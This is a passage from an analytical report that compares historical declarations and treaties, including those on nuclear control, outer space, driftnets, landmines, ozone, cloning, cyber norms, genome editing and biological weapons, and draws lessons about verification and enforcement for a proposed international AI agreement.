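The United States and the Soviet Union, then the only countries launching their own satellites, agreed with each other before the General Assembly made any declaration. On 17 October 1963, in *Question of general and complete disarmament* (UN General Assembly, 1963), the Assembly welcomed their statements that they did not intend to station nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in outer space, and called on all other states to refrain from doing so.

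On 13 December 1963, the UN General Assembly adopted the *Declaration of Legal Principles Governing the Activities of States* without a vote. Under the declaration, no state can claim territory in space or on the Moon, and governments are responsible for their companies' activities there as well as their own.

Lawyers had been pressing for rules of this kind. A few months earlier, the Institute of International Law (1963), an association of jurists, had called regulation urgent because the technology was advancing so fast. It wanted similar principles in a "generally accepted treaty or declaration", apparently with no strong preference between the two. The Soviet Union, however, wanted a treaty, while the United States preferred a resolution. The Soviet government settled for the resolution and dropped its demands to outlaw spy satellites and keep private companies out of space. In return,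 the American delegate said that the principles reflected international law as UN members accepted it, which came close to treating them as binding.

The Assembly's space committee then spent two years mainly on liability for damage and the rescue of astronauts, according to the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*. In December 1965 the Assembly asked the committee to consider drafting a treaty on the general principles, and a year later unanimously approved the text. The Outer Space Treaty entered into force on 10 October 1967, less than four years after the declaration.

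Of the five cases, this one has the best evidence that a declaration shaped a later treaty's text. The negotiators copied much of the declaration into the treaty almost word for word and cited both 1963 resolutions in its preamble (reproduced by vLex). The existing text saved them time, and neither superpower could easily reopen a principle it had accepted in public.

The evidence that it changed conduct is much weaker. As far as anyone knows, neither superpower has stationed nuclear weapons in orbit, but neither had much reason to, because a bomb in orbit is harder to control and less accurate than a missile in a silo or a submarine. Downs and his co-authors would call this a shallow commitment. There is also a selection problem, since both governments had announced the policy before the Assembly asked for it.

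Because the treaty required little of either side, weak verification was also enough. Each side could track the other's satellites from the ground but could not see what was in them. The treaty allows visits to stations on the Moon, subject to reciprocity, but provides for no inspections in orbit.

When a government saw a military advantage in orbital nuclear weapons, it came close to violating the Outer Space Treaty's ban on them. In the 1960s the Soviet Union tested a missile designed to carry a warhead part of the way round the Earth. The US government decided that this did not violate the treaty because the warhead would not complete an orbit. In 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. Russia denied it, then vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban.

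### Driftnets and a ban that never became a treaty

Driftnet fishing is the most encouraging case for supporters of non-binding texts, because a major fishing power gave up a valuable practice it had fought to keep. The nets, sometimes 48 kilometres long, hang in the open sea like walls and entangle whatever swims into them. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan used them mainly to catch squid and tuna. Their high-seas fleet grew from 592 vessels in 1980 to 782 in 1988, according to NOAA, the US ocean agency. US officials found that just a tenth of Japan's driftnet fleet had killed 1,758 whales and dolphins and 30,464 seabirds, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. May Penalize S. Korea, Taiwan Over Drift-Net Use* (1991).

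South Pacific leaders issued a declaration on large-scale driftnet fishing in July 1989 and finished a regional treaty that November. The following month, the UN General Assembly's *Large-scale pelagic driftnet fishing and its impact on the living marine resources* (1989) recommended worldwide moratoria on all large-scale driftnet fishing by 30 June 1992. It put the burden of proof on the fishing states by exempting a region only if the countries concerned jointly showed, with sound statistics, that conservation measures prevented unacceptable harm.

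By 1991 they had not met it. *Large-Scale Pelagic Drift-Net Fishing and Its Impact on the Living Marine Resources* (UN General Assembly, 1991) called for driftnet fishing to be halved by 30 June 1992 and stopped completely on the high seas by the end of that year. Both resolutions were recommendations, but they were precise enough that from 1 January 1993 anyone could tell whether a ship using a driftnet on the high seas was defying the Assembly.

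Japan opposed the ban until late in 1991. The Bangor Daily News reported that Japan proposed a rival resolution that would have let its fleet keep using the nets while designers made them less destructive. Japan later withdrew its proposal under international pressure and co-sponsored the ban, while the United States and its partners accepted a deadline six months later than they had wanted. Japan announced its change of policy on 26 November, before the Assembly adopted the resolution, so the final text cannot have caused the decision. The first resolution and the approaching vote may have contributed.

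American trade pressure is the obvious rival explanation. The United States could find out who was still fishing and punish them, the two factors in the formula *pF* from the first game above. Under bilateral agreements, foreign observers sailed on the Asian ships and satellites tracked the ships by radio beacon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Fishing Industry to Halt Use of Drift Nets*. In June 1991 the tracking system caught 21 Taiwanese and 17 South Korean vessels fishing north of the agreed limit. In August the US government formally certified the violations, the first step towards a possible ban on seafood imports. Those imports were worth $363 million from Taiwan and $335 million from South Korea the year before.

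Taiwan, which was not a UN member and had no vote on the resolutions, announced that same month that it would stop using the nets by the following July. South Korea held out longer. An official at its Washington embassy told the Los Angeles Times in November that his country's ageing driftnet ships would be useful only for hauling rubbish.

Foreign pressure alone does not explain why Japan gave up squid driftnet fishing, because Japan also faced strong pressure over whaling and kept hunting whales for what it called research. *State-Society Relations Under Foreign Pressure* (Miyaoka, 2016) compares the two cases. The difference was political, as whaling had the united support of the Fisheries Agency, the big fishing companies and members of parliament from several parties. Industry size does not explain it, since squid driftnet fishing employed about 8,000 people and whaling fewer than 1,000.

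Driftnet fishing had less support in Japan. It brought in only 1.6 percent of the value of the country's fisheries, the large companies did not strongly oppose a ban, and the Foreign Ministry wanted to protect relations with the United States before a planned summit. After the decision, the government drew up a supplementary budget that included compensation for the driftnet fishermen. Miyaoka also found that the fishermen's losses were real, because the alternative methods that officials tested caught less than a fifth as much squid.

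The *High Seas Driftnet Fisheries Enforcement Act* (U.S. Congress, 1992) made the threat of US sanctions more automatic. Once US officials identify a country whose ships still use large driftnets on the high seas, its driftnet vessels lose access to American ports. If talks fail, the president must ban imports of that country's fish. Congress justified the law by citing the 1991 resolution, including a paragraph in which the Assembly encouraged members to take measures "individually and collectively" against driftnets. The resolution contained no penalties, but it allowed the United States to present its sanctions as enforcement of a policy the whole Assembly had approved.

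*U.S. Actions Taken on Foreign Large-Scale High Seas Driftnet Fishing* (2013), a report by the US National Marine Fisheries Service, calls the ban "generally successful". Patrols in the North Pacific recorded 98 sightings of driftnet vessels in 2006, no more than three a year from 2009, and none in 2013. These figures need some care because they may count the same ship more than once, and patrols had started searching new areas in 2005. Even at the peak, the sightings were of remaining illegal vessels, not national fleets.

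The resolution and the sanctions were probably both necessary. American import bans would have looked like ordinary protectionism without the resolution, and Japan might have asked for more years of research if it had not faced the threat of those bans. The comparison is discouraging for the September Call in one respect, because the United States enforced the driftnet ban but is one of the countries the signatories need to persuade on AI.

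### Landmines and a treaty without the largest powers

Campaigners against landmines did not wait for the largest military powers. Anti-personnel mines kill and maim civilians for decades after a war, and by the mid-1990s aid groups and the Red Cross had made them notorious. In May 1996, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which now also deals with autonomous weapons, agreed by consensus to restrict the mines but not to ban them.

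That October, 50 governments met in Ottawa and declared that they would seek a ban as soon as possible. They included the United States but not Russia or China. The declaration set no deadline for a treaty. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised and annoyed some of his guests by inviting everyone back to Ottawa to sign a treaty by December 1997.

Delegates negotiated the treaty text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed a two-thirds majority to decide, so no state had a veto. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean peninsula, and did not sign when the others refused. In December, 122 states met the deadline and signed the Ottawa Convention. It entered into force on 1 March 1999, less than two and a half years after the declaration. The parties promised never to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel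 mines. They had four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land.

The Mine Ban Treaty has only light checks on compliance. Each party reports once a year, and the others can ask questions or send a fact-finding mission, a power they have seldom tried to use. Campaigners publish their own annual survey, which is often more revealing than the parties' reports. The parties have nevertheless destroyed more than 50 million mines, and recorded casualties fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, though the end of several wars must account for part of that fall.

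The rival explanation is that the campaign had already won over the governments that signed, and that most of them had little military use for the mines. Belgium, for example, had banned them in 1995. This persuasively explains why the states wanted a treaty, but it is less convincing on why they had one fourteen months later. Axworthy's invitation set a date for achieving that aim, and governments that had just declared their support in public would have found it embarrassing not to attend.

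The treaty's effect on countries outside it is harder to judge, but the norm seems to have restrained them mainly while they had little need for the mines. The United States stopped exporting them in 1992, before the Ottawa process began, and has made little use of them since 1991. President Barack Obama limited their use to Korea in 2014. Donald Trump cancelled that policy in 2020, Joe Biden restored it in 2022, and in 2024 Biden approved sending American mines to Ukraine. Russia has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine since its invasion.

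The convention banning anti-personnel mines also lost some of its parties. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland approved withdrawal because of the danger from Russia, as Lehto (2025) reported for Reuters. A withdrawal takes effect six months after a state notifies the UN. Komersant Ukrainian's *Finland has withdrawn from the convention banning anti-personnel mines* (2026) dates Lithuania's exit to the end of December 2025 and Finland's to 10 January 2026.

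Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted* (2026) says President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed a law in July 2025 to withdraw Ukraine from the Ottawa Convention, but StratPost's *Finland Exits Ottawa Anti-Landmines Treaty* (2026) says the country had taken no formal steps. Either way, the convention prevents a withdrawal from taking effect while the state is in an armed conflict.

President Alexander Stubb decided that Finland would leave the Ottawa Convention a little over a year before he launched the September Call. In *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb*, he cited Finland's long border with Russia, which is not a party to the convention, and the way Russia wages war. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs said in *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention* (2025) that leaving would allow the country to use the mines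 in its defence again. Stubb said Finland remained committed to international law, and the ministry said the same of the convention's humanitarian goals.

Stubb therefore has personal experience of the problem that the September Call faces. While Russia seemed a distant threat, Finland stayed in a treaty that Russia had not joined. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Finland decided that it could no longer accept limits that Russia did not share, as a state would in either of the games described earlier. The treaty was legally binding, but that delayed Finland's exit by only six months.

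### Ozone and the value of an agreed next step

Governments began their work on an ozone agreement with a treaty, so the case helps show whether a binding first step works better than a declaration. The Vienna ozone convention was binding but vague. The conference that adopted it in March 1985 also passed a non-binding resolution asking the UN Environment Programme to organise talks on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-depleting gases, and to hold a conference on a protocol in 1987 if possible.

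The conference took place on schedule in September 1987, and the United States, the European Community, Japan and other states agreed on the Montreal Protocol. Wealthier parties had to freeze their consumption of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s, while developing countries had ten years longer. The protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989. This required ratification by states accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption, so small countries could not bring it into force on their own.

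The negotiators also dealt with countries that stayed out. Parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties, and later to stop exporting to them, so a country that refused to join would lose both its suppliers and its customers. Barrett argues for enforcing participation in ways like this. The threat was credible because the first members made and bought most of the world's CFCs. From 1990, a fund paid for developing countries to switch to other chemicals.

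Every UN member eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and the parties have phased out about 99 percent of the controlled substances. Monitoring relies mainly on yearly data from governments, but scientists can also measure the gases in the air. In 2018 they reported unexpected emissions of one CFC and later traced a large part to eastern China. The emissions fell again after Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers. A ban is much easier to enforce when violations can be detected in the atmosphere, and secretly training an AI model leaves no evidence that is as easy to detect.

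Scientific discovery and commercial interests explain the Montreal Protocol at least as well as the Vienna Convention does. British researchers published their discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and American producers faced further regulation at home, so they had good reason to want the same limits on foreign competitors. In 1986 DuPont, which was the largest producer and well placed to sell substitutes, announced its support for international controls.

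The convention's binding status probably mattered little, because it required no reductions and governments could have started the same talks with a declaration. The resolution on further talks seems to have mattered more, because it meant diplomats already had a forum and a target date when news of the ozone hole broke.

### Dates, forums and capable states

The cases differ in whether anyone had arranged the next negotiation. Axworthy gave the landmine states a date, the Vienna delegates named a year, and the Assembly already had a committee for space. The Irish did not specify a forum, and their treaty took the longest. Nuclear weapons were also the hardest subject, so the lack of a forum explains only part of the delay. The September Call sets neither a date nor a forum for negotiations, though both are easy to add.

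In the table, "capable states" means states with the technology the text was about. The times run from the first text to the day the binding rules entered into force.

| First text | Capable states | Time to binding rules | Checking | What changed | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: Eisenhower's speech (1953) and Irish resolution (1961) | The US made the speech. Both superpowers backed the resolution, and France let it pass. | 3.6 years to the agency, 8.3 to the treaty | Inspections, narrow at first and wider after 1991 | Most states accepted inspections and stayed non-nuclear | The superpowers' own interest in limiting the spread |
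| Space: two UN resolutions (1963) | Both took part | 3.8 years | Tracking from the ground, no inspections in orbit | Little, since both already planned to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit | Low military value of bombs in orbit |
| Driftnets: UN resolutions (1989, 1991) | Japan resisted, then co-sponsored the ban. Taiwan had no vote. | No worldwide treaty | Observers, beacons, satellites and patrols | The large fleets stopped | US trade threats |
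| Landmines: Ottawa declaration (1996) | The US joined the declaration but not the treaty. Russia and China joined neither. | 2.4 years | Yearly reports and campaigners' surveys | Parties destroyed their stocks, but five later left | An earlier campaign and low military value |
| Ozone: Vienna convention (1985), itself binding but without controls | The main producers took part | 3.8 years to the controls | Yearly data and measurements of the air | CFC production almost ended | The ozone hole, substitutes and US industry's interests |

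## Past declarations that stalled, and a binding treaty that was violated

The atomic agency that followed Eisenhower's speech was the second attempt to control nuclear energy through the UN. The first had almost unanimous support in January 1946 but had failed a year later. It is one of four cases in this section where a declaration did not achieve what its sponsors wanted. The fifth case is a binding treaty that one of its main sponsors secretly violated on a very large scale.

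### Atomic energy and the order of the steps

The UN General Assembly's first resolution, *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised* (1946), passed with 47 of the UN's 51 members in favour and none against. The Assembly asked a new commission to propose ways of removing atomic weapons from national arsenals and of protecting states that kept their promises, through "inspection and other means". The commission was to work in stages, each creating the confidence needed for the next. The Assembly did not specify whether inspection or disarmament came first, so governments that disagreed about the order could all vote yes.

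That spring, American experts, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, worked out a detailed plan known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that these experts did not think inspections were enough. They wanted an international authority to control the world's uranium and run every plant with military uses. The authority would spread the plants among countries so that none would have a head start if the system collapsed.

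Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the commission, presented a tougher version on 14 June 1946. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he explained that inspection would be easier if only the authority could lawfully run dangerous plants. Any such plant in national hands would then be a violation in itself, and inspectors would not have to work out what its owner intended. Baruch added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working.

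Zaidi and Dafoe point out that Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal secrets at the start, while the United States gave up little and could still back out.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. They would consider how to ensure compliance only after that (Department of Energy, *Negotiating International Control*). National laws would set the penalties, and the veto would stay. The US ambassador in Moscow cabled that this was a "thoroughly disingenuous" attempt to obscure "the basic issue, which is inspection" (Smith, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*).

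The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, made a better argument by recalling that thirty countries had signed a protocol against gas and bacterial weapons in 1925, yet all the major states had gone on researching and stockpiling them (press report in Papers Past's *Soviet’s Proposal*). He saw little reason to expect more from a bare ban on atomic weapons. Gromyko replied in August that only cooperation between nations, not inspection, could guarantee peace (Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*).

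In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a state does worst when it restrains itself while the other races. Baruch's order of steps would have exposed the Soviet Union to that risk, and Gromyko's would have exposed the United States.

The Department of Energy's history claims that neither side showed any willingness to compromise in the following six months, but Soviet archives suggest a little more flexibility. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a scientific adviser warned in October that the Soviet position looked weak because the Soviet Union seemed to oppose all verification. In November Stalin let his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies. At the end of December, ten members of the commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland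 abstained. The plan went no further because it needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

A fairer sequence probably would not have saved the plan. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up, and that Stalin knew President Harry Truman would not give up his weapons either. The dispute over sequence was real, but it also gave two governments that wanted the bomb a respectable reason to refuse. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe put the world's stock at fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

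*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers who compare AI with nuclear energy tend to draw cautionary lessons from this failure. According to one study it reviews, the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. In the Security Council in 2026, China's ambassador made a similar complaint about AI. Any AI treaty with verification would also need to set the order of inspections and limits, because the first laboratory to admit inspectors would otherwise reveal its capabilities before its rivals had accepted any limits.

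### Human cloning and the scope of a ban

When the campaign against human cloning began, governments agreed on a specific prohibition, which is rarer than sharing an aim. After scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, hardly any government wanted laboratories to produce cloned babies. UNESCO and the World Health Organization had both condemned the idea, but only in non-binding texts. France and Germany therefore proposed a treaty in 2001, and a French diplomat told RFE/RL that they expected consensus that autumn.

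In December the Assembly agreed without a vote to start work. But it required governments to agree on a mandate before formal negotiations could begin, according to UN News' *Measures on terrorism, human cloning passed by General Assembly* (2001). Governments never reached that agreement.

Scientists can use cloning for two purposes. In reproductive cloning, doctors implant the cloned embryo in a woman, who gives birth to a child. In therapeutic cloning, researchers take stem cells from the embryo to study or treat disease, and the embryo never develops further. France and Germany proposed to ban only reproductive cloning. CGS's *Human Cloning, the United Nations, and Beyond* (2003) explains that they kept the proposal narrow because they doubted a broader one could succeed.

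The United States objected to banning only reproductive cloning. The United Nations' *In Opening Debate on Human Cloning Ban, Some Speakers Urge Outright Prohibition* summarises two arguments the US delegate made in the first debate, in February 2002. The moral argument was that such a ban would in effect authorise the creation and destruction of embryos for research. The practical argument was that nobody could control what happened to cloned embryos once laboratories had them, and that an illicit pregnancy would be virtually impossible to detect. Japan and China wanted to leave therapeutic research open. Sweden, speaking for the five Nordic countries, warned that a wider discussion could delay the work and make delegates lose sight of the goal.

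By late 2003, Costa Rica, the United States and 43 other countries were sponsoring a draft that called for a total ban, and Belgium, China, Britain and 11 others were sponsoring a rival draft. Before delegates could vote on either, Iran proposed on behalf of the Islamic states to postpone the subject for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* (2002). France and Germany voted to postpone their own treaty, presumably because they feared the committee would otherwise endorse the total ban.

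The Assembly returned to the subject in 2004, when delegates settled for a declaration to avoid a divisive vote. The vote on the declaration was divisive too. On 8 March 2005 the Assembly adopted it by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, so fewer than half of the UN's 191 members supported it. Germany voted for it and France voted against it.

The declaration asks states to ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. Governments can read this as a total ban or as permission for therapeutic cloning, depending on whether they think all cloning violates human dignity. Britain's delegate called the text a "weak, non-binding political statement" that would not affect his country's support for stem cell research, and India, Japan and South Korea also said it would not change their policies (United Nations). Norway had already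 banned both reproductive and therapeutic cloning but voted against the declaration because it lacked consensus.

UNESCO tried again a few years later. A working group recommended a treaty in 2008, preferred further dialogue in 2009 and returned to the idea of a treaty in 2010, but UNESCO dropped the matter in 2011 (Langlois, 2017, *The global governance of human cloning*). An adviser asked Germany and Brazil why they now thought it was too early for a treaty when they had thought the time was right in 2001. Member states became more sympathetic to a ban in 2015, but Langlois found no practical progress.

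Nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human, so compliance with the one prohibition everyone wanted has been good. But there is little reason to credit the declaration, because many countries have their own bans, and cloning has worked so poorly in animals that an attempt in humans would be dangerous for both mother and child.

Narrow AI agreements, which Dario Amodei suggested in the Security Council as a starting point for AI diplomacy, could stall as the cloning treaty did. *Variations and voids*, a review from 2004, reports that all countries agreed on banning reproductive cloning. They still could not put the ban into a treaty, because each side preferred no treaty to one with the other side's scope. The same could happen if governments tried to ban AI for biological weapons and one of them insisted on covering open models in general.

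### Cyber norms that governments accepted and then broke

For cyberattacks, governments resolved the dispute over wording. In June 2015, experts from 20 states, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave online. Under the norms in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber operations. They also should not attack another country's computer emergency teams or intentionally damage critical infrastructure, such as the systems that supply power or run hospitals.

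The United States had promoted several of these norms, including those on infrastructure, according to CFR's *The 2015 GGE Report*. The General Assembly then welcomed the GGE's report without a vote and called on all members to be guided by it, according to UNIDIR's *Unpacking United Nations OEWG on ICT 3 Rules Norms Principles* (2026).

The Assembly adopted that resolution on 23 December 2015, the same day that hackers cut the electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Russia had sent one of the twenty experts, and American prosecutors later charged officers of its military intelligence agency with the attack.

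Other attacks followed. In May 2017 the WannaCry software, which the United States and Britain blamed on North Korea, locked computers around the world and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. A month later Russian military hackers released NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine to companies in many countries and caused about $10 billion in damage, by the US government's estimate. American and allied agencies have since reported that Chinese state hackers had access to American energy, water and transport networks, in some cases for at least five years. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States had placed its own code in Russia's power grid.

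Not all of these operations clearly broke the norms. The norm on infrastructure covers activity that "intentionally damages" infrastructure, so hackers who get into a power grid and wait may not have violated it. The norm also applies only to activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", and governments disagree about what those obligations are online. A new group of experts tried to settle parts of that question but disbanded in 2017 without a report. The Ukrainian blackout is a much clearer case, because cutting off electricity in winter is hard to reconcile with the conduct the experts described.

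French President Emmanuel Macron responded to this record with another non-binding text, the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace. He launched it on 12 November 2018 with about 50 states and several hundred companies and organisations. Its supporters endorsed nine principles, including protecting infrastructure and elections from attack and stopping companies from hacking back at their attackers. The United States, Russia and China did not join. The Call had no procedure for checking whether supporters followed the principles.

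The United States endorsed the 2018 Paris cyber call in November 2021, when Vice President Kamala Harris visited Paris. This is encouraging for the countries behind the September Call, because it shows that a major power can endorse a text three years after its launch. However, the United States had changed presidents by then, and the text was still the same. The endorsement also required little new of the United States, which had already promoted similar norms at the UN. There is no good evidence that it changed American cyber operations. Russia and China, whose operations worried the other supporters most, did not endorse the call.

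Defenders of the norms reply that they were also meant for judging how states behave, not only for preventing attacks. The experts wrote that norms "allow the international community to assess the activities and intentions of States". Governments that jointly blame an attacker can cite a standard that the attacker's own government accepted. In February 2018 Britain, the United States and several other countries publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya within days of one another. In February 2022 Russia disabled a satellite network used by Ukraine, and the European Union later called the attack contrary to expectations that all UN members, including Russia, had set.

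This reply has some force, because joint accusations are harder to dismiss than one rival's complaint. In the earlier formula, public attribution raises *p*, the chance that others detect a breach, but the penalty *F* stayed small. The European Union's first sanctions for cyberattacks, in July 2020, were travel bans and asset freezes for six people and three organisations. Such measures are unlikely to stop a military agency in wartime. The governments making these accusations were also mostly allies, who might have acted together without the norms. Nobody outside the governments concerned knows how many attacks they considered and rejected, so the norms may have prevented some.

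### Genome editing and a scientist whom no declaration bound

The cyber norms applied to the actors that broke them, but in human genome editing the actor was a single scientist. UNESCO's member states had adopted the Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights in 1997, agreeing that reproductive cloning should not be permitted. They were less definite about heritable changes to embryos, eggs or sperm. They listed these only as an example of practices that "could be contrary to human dignity", and asked UNESCO's bioethics committee to advise on them.

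Two decades of further texts did not settle the matter. In its 2005 cloning declaration, the Assembly called on states to prohibit genetic engineering techniques "that may be contrary to human dignity", but did not specify which ones. UNESCO's committee recommended a moratorium on heritable editing in 2015, after a cheap and precise tool called CRISPR had made it practical. That December, an international summit of scientists said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society had broadly agreed.

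In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A third child was born the following year. Chinese investigators found that he had forged an ethics approval. China had guidelines from 2003 against using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, but they carried no serious penalties. Because editing a baby was not a specific crime, he was convicted of practising medicine illegally. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan.

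In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists, including some of the inventors of CRISPR techniques, proposed in *Nature* that governments voluntarily pledge not to allow heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Other scientists preferred to set out conditions under which heritable editing might one day be acceptable. Governments did not adopt a common moratorium. In 2025, three cell and gene therapy associations asked for a ten-year moratorium, and American start-ups announced plans to research embryo editing.

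National law has done more. An amendment to China's criminal code that took effect in March 2021 allows up to seven years in prison for implanting an edited or cloned embryo. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the drug regulator from considering trials that involve heritable editing. A 2020 survey of national policies by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant rules prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

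A binding regional treaty, the Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine, prohibits heritable changes to the human genome. About 30 states have ratified it, but Britain and Germany never joined. China could not have joined before 2018 without an invitation, so the treaty would not have stopped He Jiankui either.

China's 2021 law requires roughly what the declarations called for, but its timing suggests that the scandal did more to bring it about. China had accepted the UNESCO text in 1997 and left the subject to guidelines for two decades, then changed its criminal law about two years after the births. The declarations may still have helped by making it easy for scientists everywhere to condemn the experiment immediately.

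With AI, too, a company or research group takes the dangerous step, in this case training a frontier model. Its government's promise does not bind it until the government passes a law or applies an existing one. The September Call addresses companies directly but contains no means of punishing them. Chinese prosecutors could punish He, but only after the children had been born.

### A binding ban without inspectors

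Unlike all these declarations, the Biological Weapons Convention is legally binding. It opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. Its parties promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and to destroy any they already have. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union led the negotiations and became the treaty's depositaries, or official keepers. Russia has since taken over the Soviet Union's role.

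President Richard Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers doubted the weapons' military value. An early British draft of the treaty would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate some complaints, but the negotiators removed that provision. Governments that suspected a violation could still complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself.

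The Soviet government began expanding its biological weapons work at about the time the treaty was being negotiated. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. At their height, Biopreparat's laboratories and the military's employed tens of thousands of people. They prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war and built factories that could produce anthrax by the tonne.

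In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1980 the United States accused Moscow of possibly violating the Biological Weapons Convention, but it could not prove a violation without access to the site, and the weapons programme continued. Western governments learned the programme's extent only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the work had continued in breach of the convention.

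Theory predicted this outcome fairly well. The treaty had no inspections, so violations were unlikely to be detected, and the Soviet veto kept the penalty low even after the accident raised suspicions. American compliance is weak evidence that the treaty worked, because the United States had given up the weapons before the treaty.

The binding promise still had some value. The Soviet Union went to great trouble to hide its programme, which suggests it feared the consequences of exposure. When Britain and the United States confronted Moscow privately in 1990, they could point to a legal duty. In 1992 Russia agreed with them to allow visits to suspect sites, but the visits stopped within a few years, before outsiders had seen the main Russian military laboratories.

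Governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention from 1995. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and military secrets at risk. The first argument had some merit, since a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax. Data centres pose a similar problem, because the same chips can train a permitted model or a forbidden one. No party made a formal complaint to the Security Council until 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of violating the treaty. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation.

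### Where the five efforts broke down

| Case | Major powers | Scope | Checking | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | The US and the Soviet Union rejected each other's plans | Agreed aims, disputed order of steps | Proposed but never set up | Baruch wanted punishment without a veto. Nothing came of it. |
| Cloning, 2001–2005 | The US opposed China, Britain and others | The main dispute | None | None under the declaration |
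| Cyber norms, 2015 | All accepted them | Loosely worded | No UN procedure. Governments and companies investigate. | Public blame and limited sanctions |
| Genome editing, 1997 | No major opponent | Left open | Left to national authorities | None under the declaration. Prison in China, after the fact. |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | The main powers joined | A broad ban that allowed defensive research | None | A complaint to a Council with a veto |

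The first two efforts failed before anyone accepted a rule that could constrain them. The parties to the cyber norms and the Biological Weapons Convention did accept rules, but some broke them. Genome editing is an intermediate case because the rule was vague and nobody had passed it on to the person it needed to restrain.

Opposition from major powers best explains the early failures, but not the later ones, since Russia accepted the cyber norms and the Soviet Union helped write the biological weapons treaty. So even if the United States and China signed a future version of the September Call, their signatures would not be enough without a way to detect violations and penalize them. The driftnet and ozone rules provided for both, which is probably the most important difference between those successes and the failures in this section.

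Disputes over scope are hard to resolve. Vague wording got the cloning declaration through the General Assembly but left every government free to carry on as before. When France and Germany tried precise wording, it exposed the disagreement. Diplomats face the same choice between vague and precise wording on autonomous weapons, and they have kept talks going by leaving the legal form of an agreement open. Vagueness makes sense if it gives governments time to reach a real bargain, but in the cloning case they never reached one.

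### Why chosen cases cannot give a success rate

The five cases in this comparison and the five more successful ones make ten. The even split comes from how the cases were chosen, so it is not evidence that declarations work about half the time. Suppose governments had made 200 declarations about new technologies and 10 had changed conduct. Picking five of those 10 and five of the other 190 would give the same even split, although the true success rate was 5 percent.

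Famous cases are also atypical. People remember the Baruch Plan because nuclear weapons turned out to matter so much, and the landmine declaration because a treaty followed. Most declarations probably did little good or harm, and historians have had little reason to study them.

Some of the labels are also debatable. Nobody has produced a cloned baby, and Chinese law now punishes what He Jiankui did, so both cases could count as successes by a generous standard. A strict standard could exclude the space declaration, because it prohibited something neither superpower much wanted to do.

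Ten cases are also too few to separate the causes. The Biological Weapons Convention lacked both inspections and penalties, so we cannot tell from its history whether inspections alone would have been enough. Weak checking does not always make a treaty fail, as the Outer Space Treaty shows.

One well-documented case can still refute a general claim. The Soviet programme shows that making a promise binding is not enough to secure compliance, while Japan's retreat from driftnets shows that a non-binding text can help change a major power's behaviour. To find out how often either kind of text works, researchers would have to choose their cases before knowing the outcomes, and include forgotten declarations.

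## What statistical studies and experiments show about treaties and pledges

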